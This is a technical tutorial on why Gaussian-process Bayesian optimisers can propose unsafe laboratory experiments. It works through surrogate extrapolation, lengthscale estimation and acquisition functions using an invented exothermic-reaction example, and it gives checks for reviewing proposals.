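# Why Gaussian-process optimisers propose unsafe experiments, and how to prevent it

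## How a Gaussian process plans the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings for a process when every trial is slow or expensive. A chemist who tested every combination of ten temperatures, ten concentrations, ten reaction times and ten catalyst loadings would need to run ten thousand experiments. Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer. It fits a statistical model to the experiments already done, uses the model to choose the next experiment, and refits the model once the result is in. This model, called the surrogate, is quick to compute and is usually a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions that gives a predicted outcome and a standard deviation at every untested condition.

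*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces the method to work by Kushner in 1964 and Močkus in the 1970s. It describes the method as suited to problems with up to about twenty continuous inputs, a budget of at most a few hundred evaluations, and no formula or derivatives to work from.

Laboratory experiments fit that description well, but a bad trial in a reactor can boil the solvent or rupture the vessel, while a bad trial in a simulation only wastes computing time. The optimiser searches a design space, the set of all conditions it may propose. It usually scores those conditions by yield or some other measure of performance, and the score does not account for danger unless someone includes it.

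Chemists began using the method for real experiments around 2018, as automated flow reactors allowed a computer to run a reaction, analyse the product and start the next run. *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions* (Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use on high-throughput platforms, in flow reactors and in larger-scale processes, and reports that GPs are by far the most routinely used surrogate there. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes materials laboratories that connect automated synthesis and measurement to an optimiser. In one example, the optimiser tuned the growth of carbon nanotubes by adjusting temperature, water vapour and the pressures of two flammable gases, ethylene and hydrogen. It found fast-growth conditions within about 100 experiments. Engineers also use the method to tune robots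 and control systems. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 papers that did so on physical hardware, and all but one used a GP.

### The loop

The procedure is short.

1. Run a few starting experiments.
2. Fit the surrogate to all results so far.
3. Score every condition in the design space with an acquisition function, a formula that turns the surrogate's prediction and uncertainty into one number, and find the condition with the highest score.
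4. Run the experiment at that condition.
5. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

The loop ends when the budget runs out, the best result passes a target, or the surrogate's uncertainty drops below a chosen value. Steps 2 and 3 need only computation, so step 3 can easily search the whole design space, including regions far from any previous experiment.

The common advice for step 1 is to spread the starting runs across the whole design space, at random or in an evenly spaced pattern. Stenger and colleagues suggest four more runs than there are variables. They rightly make an exception for problems that call for cautious exploration, because an evenly spread start tests the extremes of the design space before the surrogate has any data.

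### The surrogate

Before any data arrive, a GP needs a prior mean $m$ and a kernel $k(x, x')$. The prior mean is the value the GP predicts where it has no relevant data. The kernel gives the covariance between the outcomes at two conditions $x$ and $x'$, which determines how strongly a result at one condition affects the prediction at the other.

Suppose that $n$ runs at conditions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gave results $y_1, \dots, y_n$, which we stack into a vector $\mathbf{y}$. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ table of kernel values between the runs, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the list of kernel values between a candidate condition $x$ and each run, and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the measurement noise. The rules for conditional probability then give the posterior mean and variance, that is, the prediction after the GP has taken in the data:

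$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y} - m)$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}(x)$$

The first formula adds a correction to the prior mean. The term $\mathbf{y} - m$ is the difference between the results and the prior mean, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ gives more weight to runs that correlate strongly with the candidate. The inverse matrix between them stops two runs at nearly the same condition from counting as independent evidence, and it reduces the weight of noisy results. The second formula starts from the prior variance $k(x,x)$ and subtracts the part that the runs have removed. The square root of this posterior variance, $\sigma(x)$, is the posterior standard deviation.

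A single run without noise makes the algebra transparent. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the run and the candidate, and $s^2$ the prior variance, the formulas collapse to

$$\mu(x) = m + \rho\,(y_1 - m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = s^2 (1 - \rho^2).$$

At the tested condition, $\rho$ is 1, so the prediction equals the measured result and the uncertainty is zero. As $\rho$ falls towards 0, the prediction returns to the prior mean and the uncertainty rises to its starting value.

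The variance formula does not include the results $\mathbf{y}$, so with the kernel's parameters held fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the runs took place. A run that went badly wrong leaves the same uncertainty as one that went smoothly. This standard deviation describes uncertainty about the underlying response, but the variance of a single reading also includes the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, which matters when one bad reading is enough to cause harm.

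Two kernels cover most practice. The squared-exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian or radial-basis-function kernel, is

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the signal standard deviation (its square is the signal variance), which sets how far outcomes typically are from the prior mean. The lengthscale $\ell$, measured in the input's units, such as degrees, sets how far away a result can be and still help predict another. Outcomes at two conditions one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two lengthscales and 0.01 at three. Functions drawn with this kernel are extremely smooth.

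The Matérn kernels allow rougher functions. They form a family with a smoothness parameter $\nu$, where $\nu = 1/2$ is the roughest member in common use, and the squared-exponential kernel is the limit as $\nu$ grows without bound. The version with $\nu = 5/2$ is a frequent default:

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{5}\,r}{\ell} + \frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{5}\,r}{\ell}\right), \qquad r = |x - x'|.$$

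Its correlations at one, two and three lengthscales are 0.52, 0.14 and 0.03, so in practice it differs only modestly from the squared-exponential kernel, and the choice of lengthscale usually matters more than the choice between the two kernels. Both assume that the response varies in the same way everywhere in the design space. Wakabayashi and Otsuka caution that abrupt changes, for instance near a phase boundary or a degradation threshold, may need a different kind of surrogate. The onset of thermal runaway in a reaction is one such change.

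When there are several inputs, users normally rescale them to a common range and often give each its own lengthscale. Without rescaling, a pressure in the hundreds of thousands of pascals would dominate a mole fraction between 0.1 and 0.2 in distance calculations. Software then tends to set the lengthscales, signal variance and noise by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. These estimates can be poor when there are only a handful of runs.

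Users give the prior mean much less thought. Most standardise their results to an average of zero and set the prior mean to zero, which is the same as setting it to the average of the data in the original units. Only three of the 110 hardware papers that Stenger and colleagues examined report a non-constant prior mean.

### Four ways to choose the next run

Let $y^*$ be the best result so far, assuming higher is better. Let $z = (\mu(x) - y^*)/\sigma(x)$ be the number of standard deviations by which the prediction at $x$ exceeds $y^*$, and let $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ be the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

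**Greedy choice** takes the condition with the highest posterior mean:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \, \mu(x).$$

One rule chooses the next experiment using only the Gaussian process's predicted mean, ignoring its uncertainty. In the textbook chapter *Optimization*, Gramacy tested this rule by minimising a standard test function with two inputs. He repeated the search from 100 random sets of twelve starting points, each time looking for the next point downhill from the current best. The searches ended in three or four different places because many of them got stuck in a local optimum.

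**Probability of improvement** is the probability, according to the surrogate, that the run will beat the best result so far:

$$\mathrm{PI}(x) = \Phi(z).$$

A tiny gain counts as much as a large one, so the rule tends to favour small and nearly certain steps.

**Expected improvement** repairs this by averaging the size of the gain, with every outcome below $y^*$ counted as a gain of zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu(x) - y^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(z).$$

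The first term rewards a high prediction and the second rewards uncertainty. For a given prediction, more uncertainty always raises the score. Where $\sigma(x)$ is zero, the score is the larger of $\mu(x) - y^*$ and zero. Frazier calls expected improvement the most commonly used acquisition function.

**The upper confidence bound** adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x).$$

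This is an optimistic bound, a high but plausible value for the outcome. The number $\beta$ controls how much the search favours uncertain conditions. Theory gives values of $\beta$ that guarantee convergence, but in practice they can cause too much exploration, and most users set $\beta$ to a constant. The corresponding pessimistic bound is $\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x)$. Papers on minimisation swap the signs and call the optimistic bound a lower confidence bound, which can cause confusion when comparing formulas.

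A made-up comparison shows how much the rules can differ. The best yield so far is 60%. Candidate A has a predicted yield of 61% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and candidate B has a predicted yield of 55% with a standard deviation of 12 points.

| Rule | Candidate A | Candidate B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (posterior mean) | 61% | 55% | A |
| Probability of improvement | 0.84 | 0.34 | A |
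| Expected improvement | 1.08 points | 2.70 points | B |
| Upper confidence bound, β = 2 | 63% | 79% | B |

Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound both pick B, even though the surrogate predicts a worse yield there than the laboratory already has. This is deliberate, because B probably won't improve the yield, but its wide uncertainty leaves room for a large gain. A search that never took such chances would get stuck, as Gramacy's greedy searches did. Uncertainty is also large far from earlier runs, so rewarding it can pull proposals towards the edge of the design space.

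### Two kinds of constraint and two kinds of promise

A known constraint is a limit that somebody can check before the experiment runs, such as the maximum temperature of a heating jacket or any rule that a formula can evaluate from the proposed settings alone. The optimiser can satisfy such a constraint exactly by excluding the forbidden conditions from the search in step 3.

An unknown constraint is a limit whose violation can be detected only by running the experiment. A limit on the peak temperature inside a reactor is a typical example, because the operator chooses the set temperature but the chemistry determines how far the mixture's temperature rises above it. The run may return a number, such as the peak temperature, or only whether it passed or failed. In either case, the optimiser needs a model of the constraint to predict whether an untested condition will satisfy it.

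Methods for unknown constraints differ in what they promise. Writing $f$ for the objective, $g$ for the constrained quantity and $g_{\max}$ for its limit, constrained Bayesian optimisation looks for

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \le g_{\max},$$

and the limit binds only the final answer. Runs along the way may break it, and their results help to locate the boundary. Safe Bayesian optimisation requires $g(x_i) \le g_{\max}$ for every run $i$, at least with high probability, which means that it needs one or more conditions already known to be safe as a place to start. A few methods sit in between and allow a fixed number of failures. Stenger and colleagues, whose definitions these are, give the temperature of a chemical reactor as an example of a limit that calls for the safe version.

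A "constrained" method relies on learning from violations, but a person reviewing a campaign could easily take the name to mean that the equipment will stay within its limits. Learning from violations is reasonable if a violation spoils a sample, but unacceptable if it ruptures a vessel.

### The running example

The following reaction is invented, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. It is exothermic (it gives off heat), and the only variable is the set temperature, which can be between 40 and 140 °C. Overheating is how far the mixture's peak temperature rises above the set temperature. More than 25 K of overheating (a difference of 25 °C) is unsafe.

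The laboratory has done two runs. At 60 °C the yield was 40% and the mixture overheated by 4 K. At 80 °C the yield was 60% and it overheated by 10 K. In truth, overheating grows 2.5-fold for every 20 °C:

$$\text{overheating} = 4 \times 2.5^{(T-60)/20} \text{ K}.$$

| Set temperature | Yield | True overheating | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | not measured | 1.6 K | safe |
| 60 °C | 40% | 4 K | safe, run done |
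| 80 °C | 60% | 10 K | safe, run done |
| 100 °C | not measured | 25 K | at the limit |
| 120 °C | not measured | 62.5 K | unsafe |
| 140 °C | not measured | 156 K | unsafe |

Temperatures above 100 °C, two fifths of the design space, are therefore unsafe. The range from 40 to 140 °C is a known constraint, and the 25 K limit is an unknown one. The plain optimiser receives only temperatures and yields, not the two overheating figures from which a chemist might guess that another 20 °C would bring the mixture to the limit.

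Two starting runs are fewer than the five usually advised for one variable. Spread evenly over the design space, those five would fall at 40, 65, 90, 115 and 140 °C, and the run at 115 °C would overheat by about 50 K. In this reaction, the standard starting design would break the safety limit twice before an acquisition function had chosen any experiments.

The surrogate for the yield is a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, no measurement noise, a signal standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a prior mean of 50%, the average of the two results. Only the lengthscale is not yet set, because two runs are too few to estimate it.

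## What the surrogate predicts outside its data, and how to check it

A GP with a constant prior mean and a squared-exponential or Matérn kernel returns to its prior at conditions many lengthscales from every run. Both kernels are stationary, meaning that the correlation between two conditions depends only on how far apart they are, and in both it shrinks towards zero with distance. In the running example, the yield rose from 40% at 60 °C to 60% at 80 °C, but the surrogate does not continue that trend. At much hotter settings it predicts 50%, give or take 15 points, which is lower than the yield already measured at 80 °C.

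Falsely high predictions occur within a few lengthscales of the data, where the fitted curve can keep rising before it turns back towards the prior mean. They also occur when the prior mean is too high, or when the modeller replaces a constant mean with a rising trend.

For the two runs of the example, the formula for the posterior mean reduces to

$$\mu(T) = 50 + \frac{10}{1-r}\,\bigl[\rho_{80}(T) - \rho_{60}(T)\bigr],$$

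where $\rho_{80}(T)$ and $\rho_{60}(T)$ are the correlations between temperature $T$ and the two runs, and $r$ is the correlation between the runs themselves. With a lengthscale of 20 °C, $r$ is 0.61 and the factor in front of the bracket is 25. The prediction peaks at 64% near 91 °C and is back to 53% at 120 °C.

With a lengthscale of 40 °C, $r$ is 0.88 and the factor is 85. Runs this strongly correlated should give similar yields, so the fitted curve has to be steep to account for a gap of 20 points, and it stays steep well past the last run. The predicted yield reaches 75% near 110 °C, 30 °C hotter than the laboratory has tried. At that temperature the mixture would overheat by about 40 K.

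| Lengthscale | Highest prediction | At 100 °C | At 120 °C | At 140 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 60% at 82 °C | 52 ± 15 | 50 ± 15 | 50 ± 15 |
| 20 °C | 64% at 91 °C | 62 ± 11 | 53 ± 15 | 50 ± 15 |
| 40 °C | 75% at 110 °C | 73 ± 4 | 74 ± 10 | 66 ± 13 |
| 80 °C | 98% at 140 °C | 78 ± 1 | 91 ± 4 | 98 ± 6 |

(The entries after the ± are one posterior standard deviation, in percentage points.)

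The peak is roughly one lengthscale above the midpoint of the two runs' temperatures, so a longer lengthscale moves it to a higher temperature as well as making it taller. As the lengthscale grows without limit, the curve approaches the straight line through the two results, which reaches an impossible 120% at 140 °C. All four curves in the table pass exactly through both results, so plotting the fit against the data can't show which curve is better. The predictions beyond 80 °C depend almost entirely on the choice of lengthscale.

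### Lengthscales fitted to a handful of runs

Software normally makes that choice by maximum likelihood. Without measurement noise, this means minimising

$$(\mathbf{y}-m)^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m) + \log\det K.$$

The data-fit term is large when the results would be unlikely under the kernel. The complexity term, $\log\det K$, falls as the runs become more strongly correlated, and it tends to minus infinity as the lengthscale grows. The data-fit term usually keeps the fitted lengthscale from growing indefinitely, because a very long lengthscale cannot account for results that differ. If the results do not differ, the fitted lengthscale can grow without limit.

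Karvonen and Oates (2022) proved this piece of folklore in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*. If two or more noise-free results all lie the same distance above the prior mean, or all the same distance below it, the maximum-likelihood lengthscale is infinite, and the fitted surrogate predicts that same value everywhere with a standard deviation of zero. The theorem covers the Matérn kernels, and a companion result covers the squared-exponential kernel with one input. If both runs in the example had given 40%, the surrogate would predict 40% at 140 °C with no uncertainty, although the experiments were 60 and 80 °C away. A chemist who starts cautiously, at temperatures where little happens yet, may well get flat results like these.

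The same work shows that the trouble also arises when results are only nearly constant. Two data sets can differ by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead to predictive distributions that barely overlap, which is why mathematicians would call the problem ill-posed.

The running example fails in the opposite direction. If we centre the two results on their average and fit the signal variance along with the lengthscale, the expression above reduces to $\log[(1+r)/(1-r)]$ plus a constant. This is smallest at $r = 0$, so the best-fitting lengthscale is zero whenever the two yields differ. The surrogate then predicts 50% ± 10 points at every temperature except the two tested ones. With yields of 40% and 41%, it would predict 40.5% ± 0.5 points at every other temperature, which is far too confident for a reaction at 140 °C.

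With several inputs, the failure can affect only one of them. Karvonen and Oates prove that if the runs form a grid and the results do not change along one input, maximum likelihood gives that input an infinite lengthscale, so the surrogate in effect ignores it. Statisticians value this behaviour as a way to find irrelevant inputs, but it is hazardous in a reactor. A yield that does not change between 60 and 80 °C gives no information about heat release at 130 °C, yet the fitted surrogate treats 130 °C as no different from 80 °C. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) describes how the optimiser can then propose experiments at the boundary of the ignored input's range, with a low stated uncertainty.

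Collecting more runs helps, but it can also make the surrogate overconfident about untested conditions. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011) examines expected improvement when the signal variance is estimated by maximum likelihood. For a fixed lengthscale, that estimate is a sum divided by the number of runs, and the sum is bounded for any given smooth response. The estimated signal standard deviation therefore shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of runs, even in untested regions. As a result, there are smooth functions on which the search, with probability arbitrarily close to one, never gets within some fixed distance of the optimum. The paper's counterexample looks reasonable apart from some flat stretches. Bull corrects the estimate by not dividing by the number of runs. The paper is concerned with missing the optimum,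 but the overconfidence that causes this is just as relevant to safety.

Several obvious repairs do not work. Karvonen and Oates show that choosing the lengthscale by leave-one-out cross-validation (predicting each run from all the others) also gives an infinite lengthscale on flat data. Fitting the signal variance at the same time, or adding a fitted trend, does not help. A measurement-noise term keeps the standard deviation above zero, but in their numerical experiments the fitted lengthscale still became infinite once the assumed noise was large enough. The surrogate then models all runs as repeated readings of a single constant. With two runs and a noise of 1.5 points, its standard deviation for the yield at 140 °C would be about 1 point.

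A prior on the lengthscale $\ell$, a probability distribution describing which values are plausible before any data arrive, can keep the estimate finite. The software then maximises the likelihood times this prior, which is called maximum a posteriori estimation. The estimate stays finite for any data if the prior density $p(\ell)$ has a thin enough tail. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$ and $n$ runs, the condition is that $\ell^{\nu n}\,p(\ell)$ tends to zero as $\ell$ grows. Log-normal and gamma distributions meet this condition for every $n$, and so do hard upper bounds. A prior whose tail falls only as a power of $\ell$ fails it once $n$ is large enough.

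Karvonen and Oates call this remedy rather arbitrary, since the prior then determines the estimate. With five runs it does, and it is hard to see what else should, because a chemist who has run similar reactions knows more about how quickly yield changes with temperature than anyone could learn from five results. Stenger and colleagues recommend this remedy as the default, with log-normal, gamma or bounded priors. To get a realistic range for the noise, they suggest repeating one starting condition several times before the search begins.

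Priors meant to speed up a search may not suit a cautious campaign. Hvarfner and colleagues note that the typical distance between random points in a cube grows as the square root of the number of inputs. With many inputs, a surrogate with a fixed lengthscale therefore learns almost nothing from its data. With 18 inputs and a lengthscale of half the cube's side, a squared-exponential surrogate needs about 3,000 runs before its results correlate noticeably, and with 24 inputs 5,000 runs are not enough. Hvarfner and colleagues scale the prior on the lengthscale with the square root of the number of inputs, so that going from two inputs to eight doubles it. This made ordinary Bayesian optimisation much better on their benchmarks. However, longer lengthscales mean bolder extrapolation with smaller stated errors, as the table above shows, and the benchmarks did not measure the consequences in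 a plant.

One can average the predictions over many lengthscales instead of choosing one, weighting each by its prior probability times its likelihood. The variance of the averaged prediction is the average of the individual variances plus the variance between the individual means. Suppose the lengthscale in the example is 20 or 40 °C with equal weight. At 120 °C the two surrogates predict 53 ± 15 and 74 ± 10, and the average is 64 ± 16. The combined standard deviation is larger than either individual one because it also includes the difference between the two means. Averaging takes more computing time, but this hardly matters when each experiment takes hours.

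### Untested conditions count as average

When the results are standardised, the surrogate predicts the average observed result for any condition far from its data. De Ath, Fieldsend and Everson (2020), in *What do you Mean?*, note that standardising, which is common practice, also matches the prior variance to the spread of the results.

The average also changes as the campaign proceeds, and a successful search makes conditions far from the data look more promising and less uncertain. Suppose the laboratory does eight more runs between 85 and 95 °C, all yielding 62%. The average of the ten results is now 59.6%, so the predicted yield at 140 °C rises from 50% to about 60%, although nobody has run anything near that temperature. The spread of the results falls from 10 to 6.6 percentage points, which lowers the stated uncertainty at 140 °C as well.

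De Ath and colleagues compared eight prior means: the average, median, best and worst observed results, linear and quadratic trends, and two flexible regressions (a random forest and a network of radial basis functions). They tested each on ten standard functions with two to ten inputs, repeating every search from 51 different starting sets. Each search began with two runs per input and stopped at 200 runs in total. The surrogate had a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$ and parameters set by maximum likelihood. The table gives the median gap between the best value found and the true optimum (lower is better) for expected improvement on the functions with five or more inputs.

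| Prior mean | Ackley (5 inputs) | Hartmann (6) | Michalewicz (10) | Rosenbrock (10) | Styblinski–Tang (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | 4.27 | 0.0040 | 0.072 | 838 | 64.7 |
| Worst result | 1.66 | 0.0007 | 0.028 | 695 | 28.4 |
| Best result | 4.64 | 0.0033 | 1.39 | 700 | 81.5 |
| Linear trend | 16.5 | 0.0121 | 1.30 | 1,930 | 110 |

Setting the prior mean to the worst result so far worked best on these functions, and it was statistically indistinguishable from the best choice on nine of all ten functions. De Ath and colleagues explain that conditions far from the data then have a poor predicted value, so the optimiser stays near good results for longer. With the upper confidence bound, no prior mean was consistently best, probably because they multiplied the standard deviation by 3 to 6, which outweighed the mean. The advantage also disappeared on practical problems, where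 using the worst result did about as well as using the average in two robot-pushing tasks and the design of a pipe.

This is encouraging for a laboratory, since the more cautious prior mean performed no worse. However, the experiment did not count unsafe runs, and every search began with points spread over the whole design space. The result has not changed common practice either. Six years later, Stenger and colleagues still recommend a zero or constant mean with standardised results, arguing that users seldom know anything better.

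A low prior mean also has a limited effect near the data. In the running example, with a lengthscale of 20 °C, prior means of 40, 50 and 60% give predictions of 44, 53 and 62% at 120 °C, so the prediction there depends strongly on the prior mean. With a lengthscale of 40 °C, lowering the prior mean from 50% to 40% only reduces the predicted peak from 75% to 72% and moves it from 110 to 106 °C. The slope between the two runs causes the overshoot, and only a shorter lengthscale or another run will substantially reduce it.

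In the robotics paper *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search*, Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017) recall an early finding about the constant prior mean. Setting it too high makes real results look mediocre and drives excessive exploration, while setting it too low makes the search greedy. For a reactor with an unmapped hazard, it is better to set the constant too low than too high.

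### Trends and simulations as prior means

With a linear or quadratic prior mean, the surrogate returns to the trend far from the data instead of levelling off. If the trend slopes upwards, the highest prediction lies at the edge of the design space. In the example, a straight line fits the two runs exactly, so the residuals are zero. Maximum likelihood then makes the lengthscale infinite, for the same reason as with flat data, and the surrogate predicts a yield of 120% at 140 °C with a standard deviation of zero.

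Trends have not found better optima consistently enough to justify this risk. In the comparison by De Ath and colleagues, linear and quadratic means offered no general advantage, and the one clear exception was a test function that is itself roughly bowl-shaped. Other evidence is mixed. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark by Le Riche and Picheny in which a quadratic mean looked promising on synthetic functions, and a 2022 study in which Stenger and Abel could not confirm the benefit when tuning simulated controllers. They also mention an engine calibration that used a quadratic mean on real hardware. A constant mean is the sensible default unless there is a physical reason for the trend. A predicted yield above 100% is a clear sign that a trend has been extrapolated too far.

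A simulation can provide such a reason. *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators* (Boltz, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) used neural networks trained on simulated or historical data as prior means. In simulated tuning of an electron injector with 13 settings, even inaccurate networks sped up the first ten steps if their predictions correlated strongly with the truth. A network with a negative correlation did worse than a constant. When nine settings were tuned on the real injector, the network's predictions correlated only weakly with the measurements (0.29). In only four searches of each kind, the constant prior mean needed five more steps on average to reach the same beam size, but it had overtaken the network after about ten steps.

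Their repair is to let the simulation fade. The prior mean becomes

$$m'(x) = w\,m(x) + (1-w)\,c,$$

with $c$ a constant and $w$ falling from 1 to 0 over the first ten steps. Alternatively, $w$ can follow the correlation between the network's predictions and the results so far, minus a threshold of 0.2, so that a model which disagrees with the measurements loses its influence. Either rule brought the performance of a badly wrong network close to that of a constant.

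A chemist could use a kinetic model of the reaction in the same way. The correlation rule would detect a model that is wrong about the conditions already tested, but not one that is accurate from 60 to 80 °C and omits a decomposition reaction that sets in at 115 °C. The prior mean would then predict a high yield even at temperatures where decomposition occurs, and $w$ would stay high because the model agreed well with the early runs.

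To choose between several candidate prior means, Pautrat and colleagues multiply each candidate's likelihood by the expected improvement it predicts. They include expected improvement because early results are usually poor, so the likelihood alone would favour a prior mean that predicts nothing will work. In a simulated task with a five-jointed arm and ten candidates, repeated 30 times, their rule reached the target after seven or eight trials, while a search without a prior needed more than 20. The rule deliberately favours optimistic prior means, so a laboratory that worries about untested conditions should use the likelihood alone.

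### Sudden changes

The errors described so far concern parameters that a user can adjust. Ignition, decomposition and the onset of runaway, however, violate the kernel's assumption that the response varies uniformly, which makes both the prediction and its stated standard deviation wrong.

Suppose the yield in the example keeps rising to 70% at 100 °C, but the product decomposes above 110 °C, leaving a yield of 5% at 120 °C. The surrogate with a lengthscale of 40 °C predicted 74 ± 10 at 120 °C, so the result is seven standard deviations below the prediction. If the laboratory adds this result to the data and keeps the lengthscale and prior mean, the surrogate predicts 44 ± 1.4 at 100 °C, where the true yield is 18 standard deviations higher. The surrogate also predicts a yield of about minus 20% at 140 °C.

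The kernel makes the surrogate predict a gradual change where the response drops sharply. With fixed kernel parameters, the predicted standard deviation doesn't depend on the measured results, so even a result that contradicts the kernel makes the surrogate more certain. Refitting helps somewhat, because a shorter lengthscale explains the sharp drop better. With a lengthscale of 20 °C, the prediction at 100 °C becomes 37 ± 8, which is still four standard deviations too low. The shorter lengthscale also applies between 60 and 80 °C, where the response changes gradually, so the surrogate now gives too little weight to nearby measurements there.

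A non-stationary kernel lets the lengthscale vary across the design space. Stenger and colleagues report promising results with such kernels, though nearly everyone in their survey used stationary ones. Non-stationary kernels have more parameters, and a dozen runs are hardly enough to estimate them. It is simpler to restrict the surrogate to conditions on one side of the change. Both approaches require knowing roughly where the change lies. Before any run has crossed it, that knowledge must come from the chemistry, for instance from a calorimeter test of when the product begins to decompose.

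A successful search does not prove that the surrogate predicts sharp changes well. The robot-pushing tasks of De Ath and colleagues have sharp changes where a small shift in the robot's starting position makes it miss the object. Using a random forest as the prior mean gave the best searches in three of four comparisons. But when they measured the surrogates' predictions at 1,000 points across the design space, the random forest's errors were comparatively large. They suggest that it may have been accurate only near the optimum, which is enough to find a good setting but doesn't help in judging settings far from it.

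### Checking a proposal before running it

A reviewer can test a surrogate in an afternoon, without new experiments. The procedure below applies to any proposal outside the tested region.

1. **Refit under several lengthscales.** Use the fitted value, half of it, double it, and whatever a chemist considers plausible. Record the prediction and standard deviation at the proposed condition each time. At 120 °C the surrogates in the table above range from 50 to 91%, which means that the data say almost nothing about that temperature. A prediction that hardly moves deserves more trust, unless all of the fits have simply returned to the prior mean.

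2. **Hold out the outermost runs and predict them.** Remove the hottest or most concentrated runs, refit everything, including the standardisation, and predict the missing results. Leave-one-out tests mostly measure interpolation, because nearly every run has neighbours on both sides. The distance from the remaining runs to the held-out ones should match the distance from the full data to the proposal. Predicting 80 °C from 60 °C tests a jump of 20 °C, which is weak support for a jump of 40 °C.

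3. **Compare the errors with the stated uncertainty.** For each held-out result $y$, compute

$$z = \frac{y - \mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma_n^2}}.$$

If the surrogate is calibrated, meaning its predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors, about 68% of these values lie between −1 and 1 and about 95% between −2 and 2.

4. **Measure the distance from the data in lengthscales.** For a proposal $x$ with inputs $x_j$ and lengthscales $\ell_j$, the distance to the nearest run is

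$$d(x) = \min_i \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{x_j - x_{ij}}{\ell_j}\right)^2},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is input $j$ of run $i$. Beyond about two lengthscales, the prediction is little more than the prior mean.

The hold-out test is informative even in the running example, although it is crude with only two runs. Without the run at 80 °C, the prior mean becomes 40%, the only remaining result, and the surrogate predicts 40% at 80 °C for every lengthscale. The true yield is 60%, which is 20 points higher. With the signal standard deviation kept at 15 points, $z$ is 1.3 for a lengthscale of 10 °C, 1.7 for 20 °C, 2.8 for 40 °C and 5.4 for 80 °C. A 20-point rise over 20 °C is hard to reconcile with a lengthscale of 80 °C, and 40 °C looks doubtful. This matters because the predictions for those two lengthscales peaked beyond the safe limit.

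The distance test can also fail if the fitted lengthscale is too long. The proposal at 110 °C is 0.75 lengthscales from the data if the lengthscale is 40 °C, but 1.5 if it is 20 °C. Overestimating the lengthscale makes the surrogate overconfident and also makes the proposal look close, so a reviewer should compute the distance with the shortest plausible lengthscale and separately check whether any input falls outside the range already tested. Small changes also add up across many inputs. A proposal that differs from the nearest run by half a lengthscale in each of ten inputs is 1.6 lengthscales away from it.

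Calibration tests on a handful of runs have little power, so a failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If the stated standard deviation is half what it should be, each held-out result still falls within two stated standard deviations 68% of the time. If the errors are also independent, and passing requires every result to fall within that range, the surrogate passes 47% of the time with two held-out runs and 15% of the time with five.

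Checking against existing runs cannot reveal a change that has no effect on them. A decomposition that begins at 115 °C does not affect yields at 60 and 80 °C, so lengthscales fitted to those yields and hold-out tests on them cannot detect it. Bull shows mathematically that a function can look arbitrarily smooth in the data yet have a spike where nobody has sampled, so every estimate of its roughness must sometimes be badly wrong. Guaranteed error bounds have the same weakness because they rely on an assumed limit to that roughness.

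The checks also cover only the quantity that the surrogate predicts. The mixture would overheat by 62.5 K at 120 °C even if the surrogate passed all four checks and predicted the yield there to within a tenth of a point.

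## How the acquisition function turns extrapolation into an unsafe proposal

A surrogate only makes predictions, and the acquisition function turns them into an experiment. It can propose an unsafe run for four reasons:

- The predicted mean is falsely high at untested conditions, because the fitted curve overshoots the data.
- The rule adds a reward for uncertainty, which is largest far from earlier runs.
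- Taking the maximum over many candidates picks out conditions where the surrogate errs on the high side.
- The objective has no term for danger, so a dangerous condition scores as well as a harmless one with the same predicted yield.

Several of these can act on the same proposal, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

### The reward for uncertainty

In the running example, suppose the laboratory uses the upper confidence bound with a multiplier $\beta$ of 2, so that the score is the posterior mean plus two standard deviations. For two noise-free runs, the standard deviation is

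$$\sigma(T) = 15\sqrt{1 - \frac{\rho_{60}^2 + \rho_{80}^2 - 2r\,\rho_{60}\,\rho_{80}}{1-r^2}},$$

with the correlations defined as before. With a lengthscale of 20 °C, a candidate at 106 °C has a correlation of 0.43 with the run at 80 °C and 0.07 with the run at 60 °C. The mean there is 59%, the standard deviation is 13 points, and the score is 85, the highest in the design space. At 106 °C, each further degree lowers the predicted yield by half a point and raises the standard deviation by a quarter of a point. The rule doubles the latter, so the two effects cancel.

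The surrogate predicts a slightly lower yield at 106 °C than the laboratory has already measured at 80 °C. The acquisition function proposes the experiment at 106 °C only because the prediction there is so uncertain. The mixture would overheat by 33 K, which exceeds the limit of 25 K.

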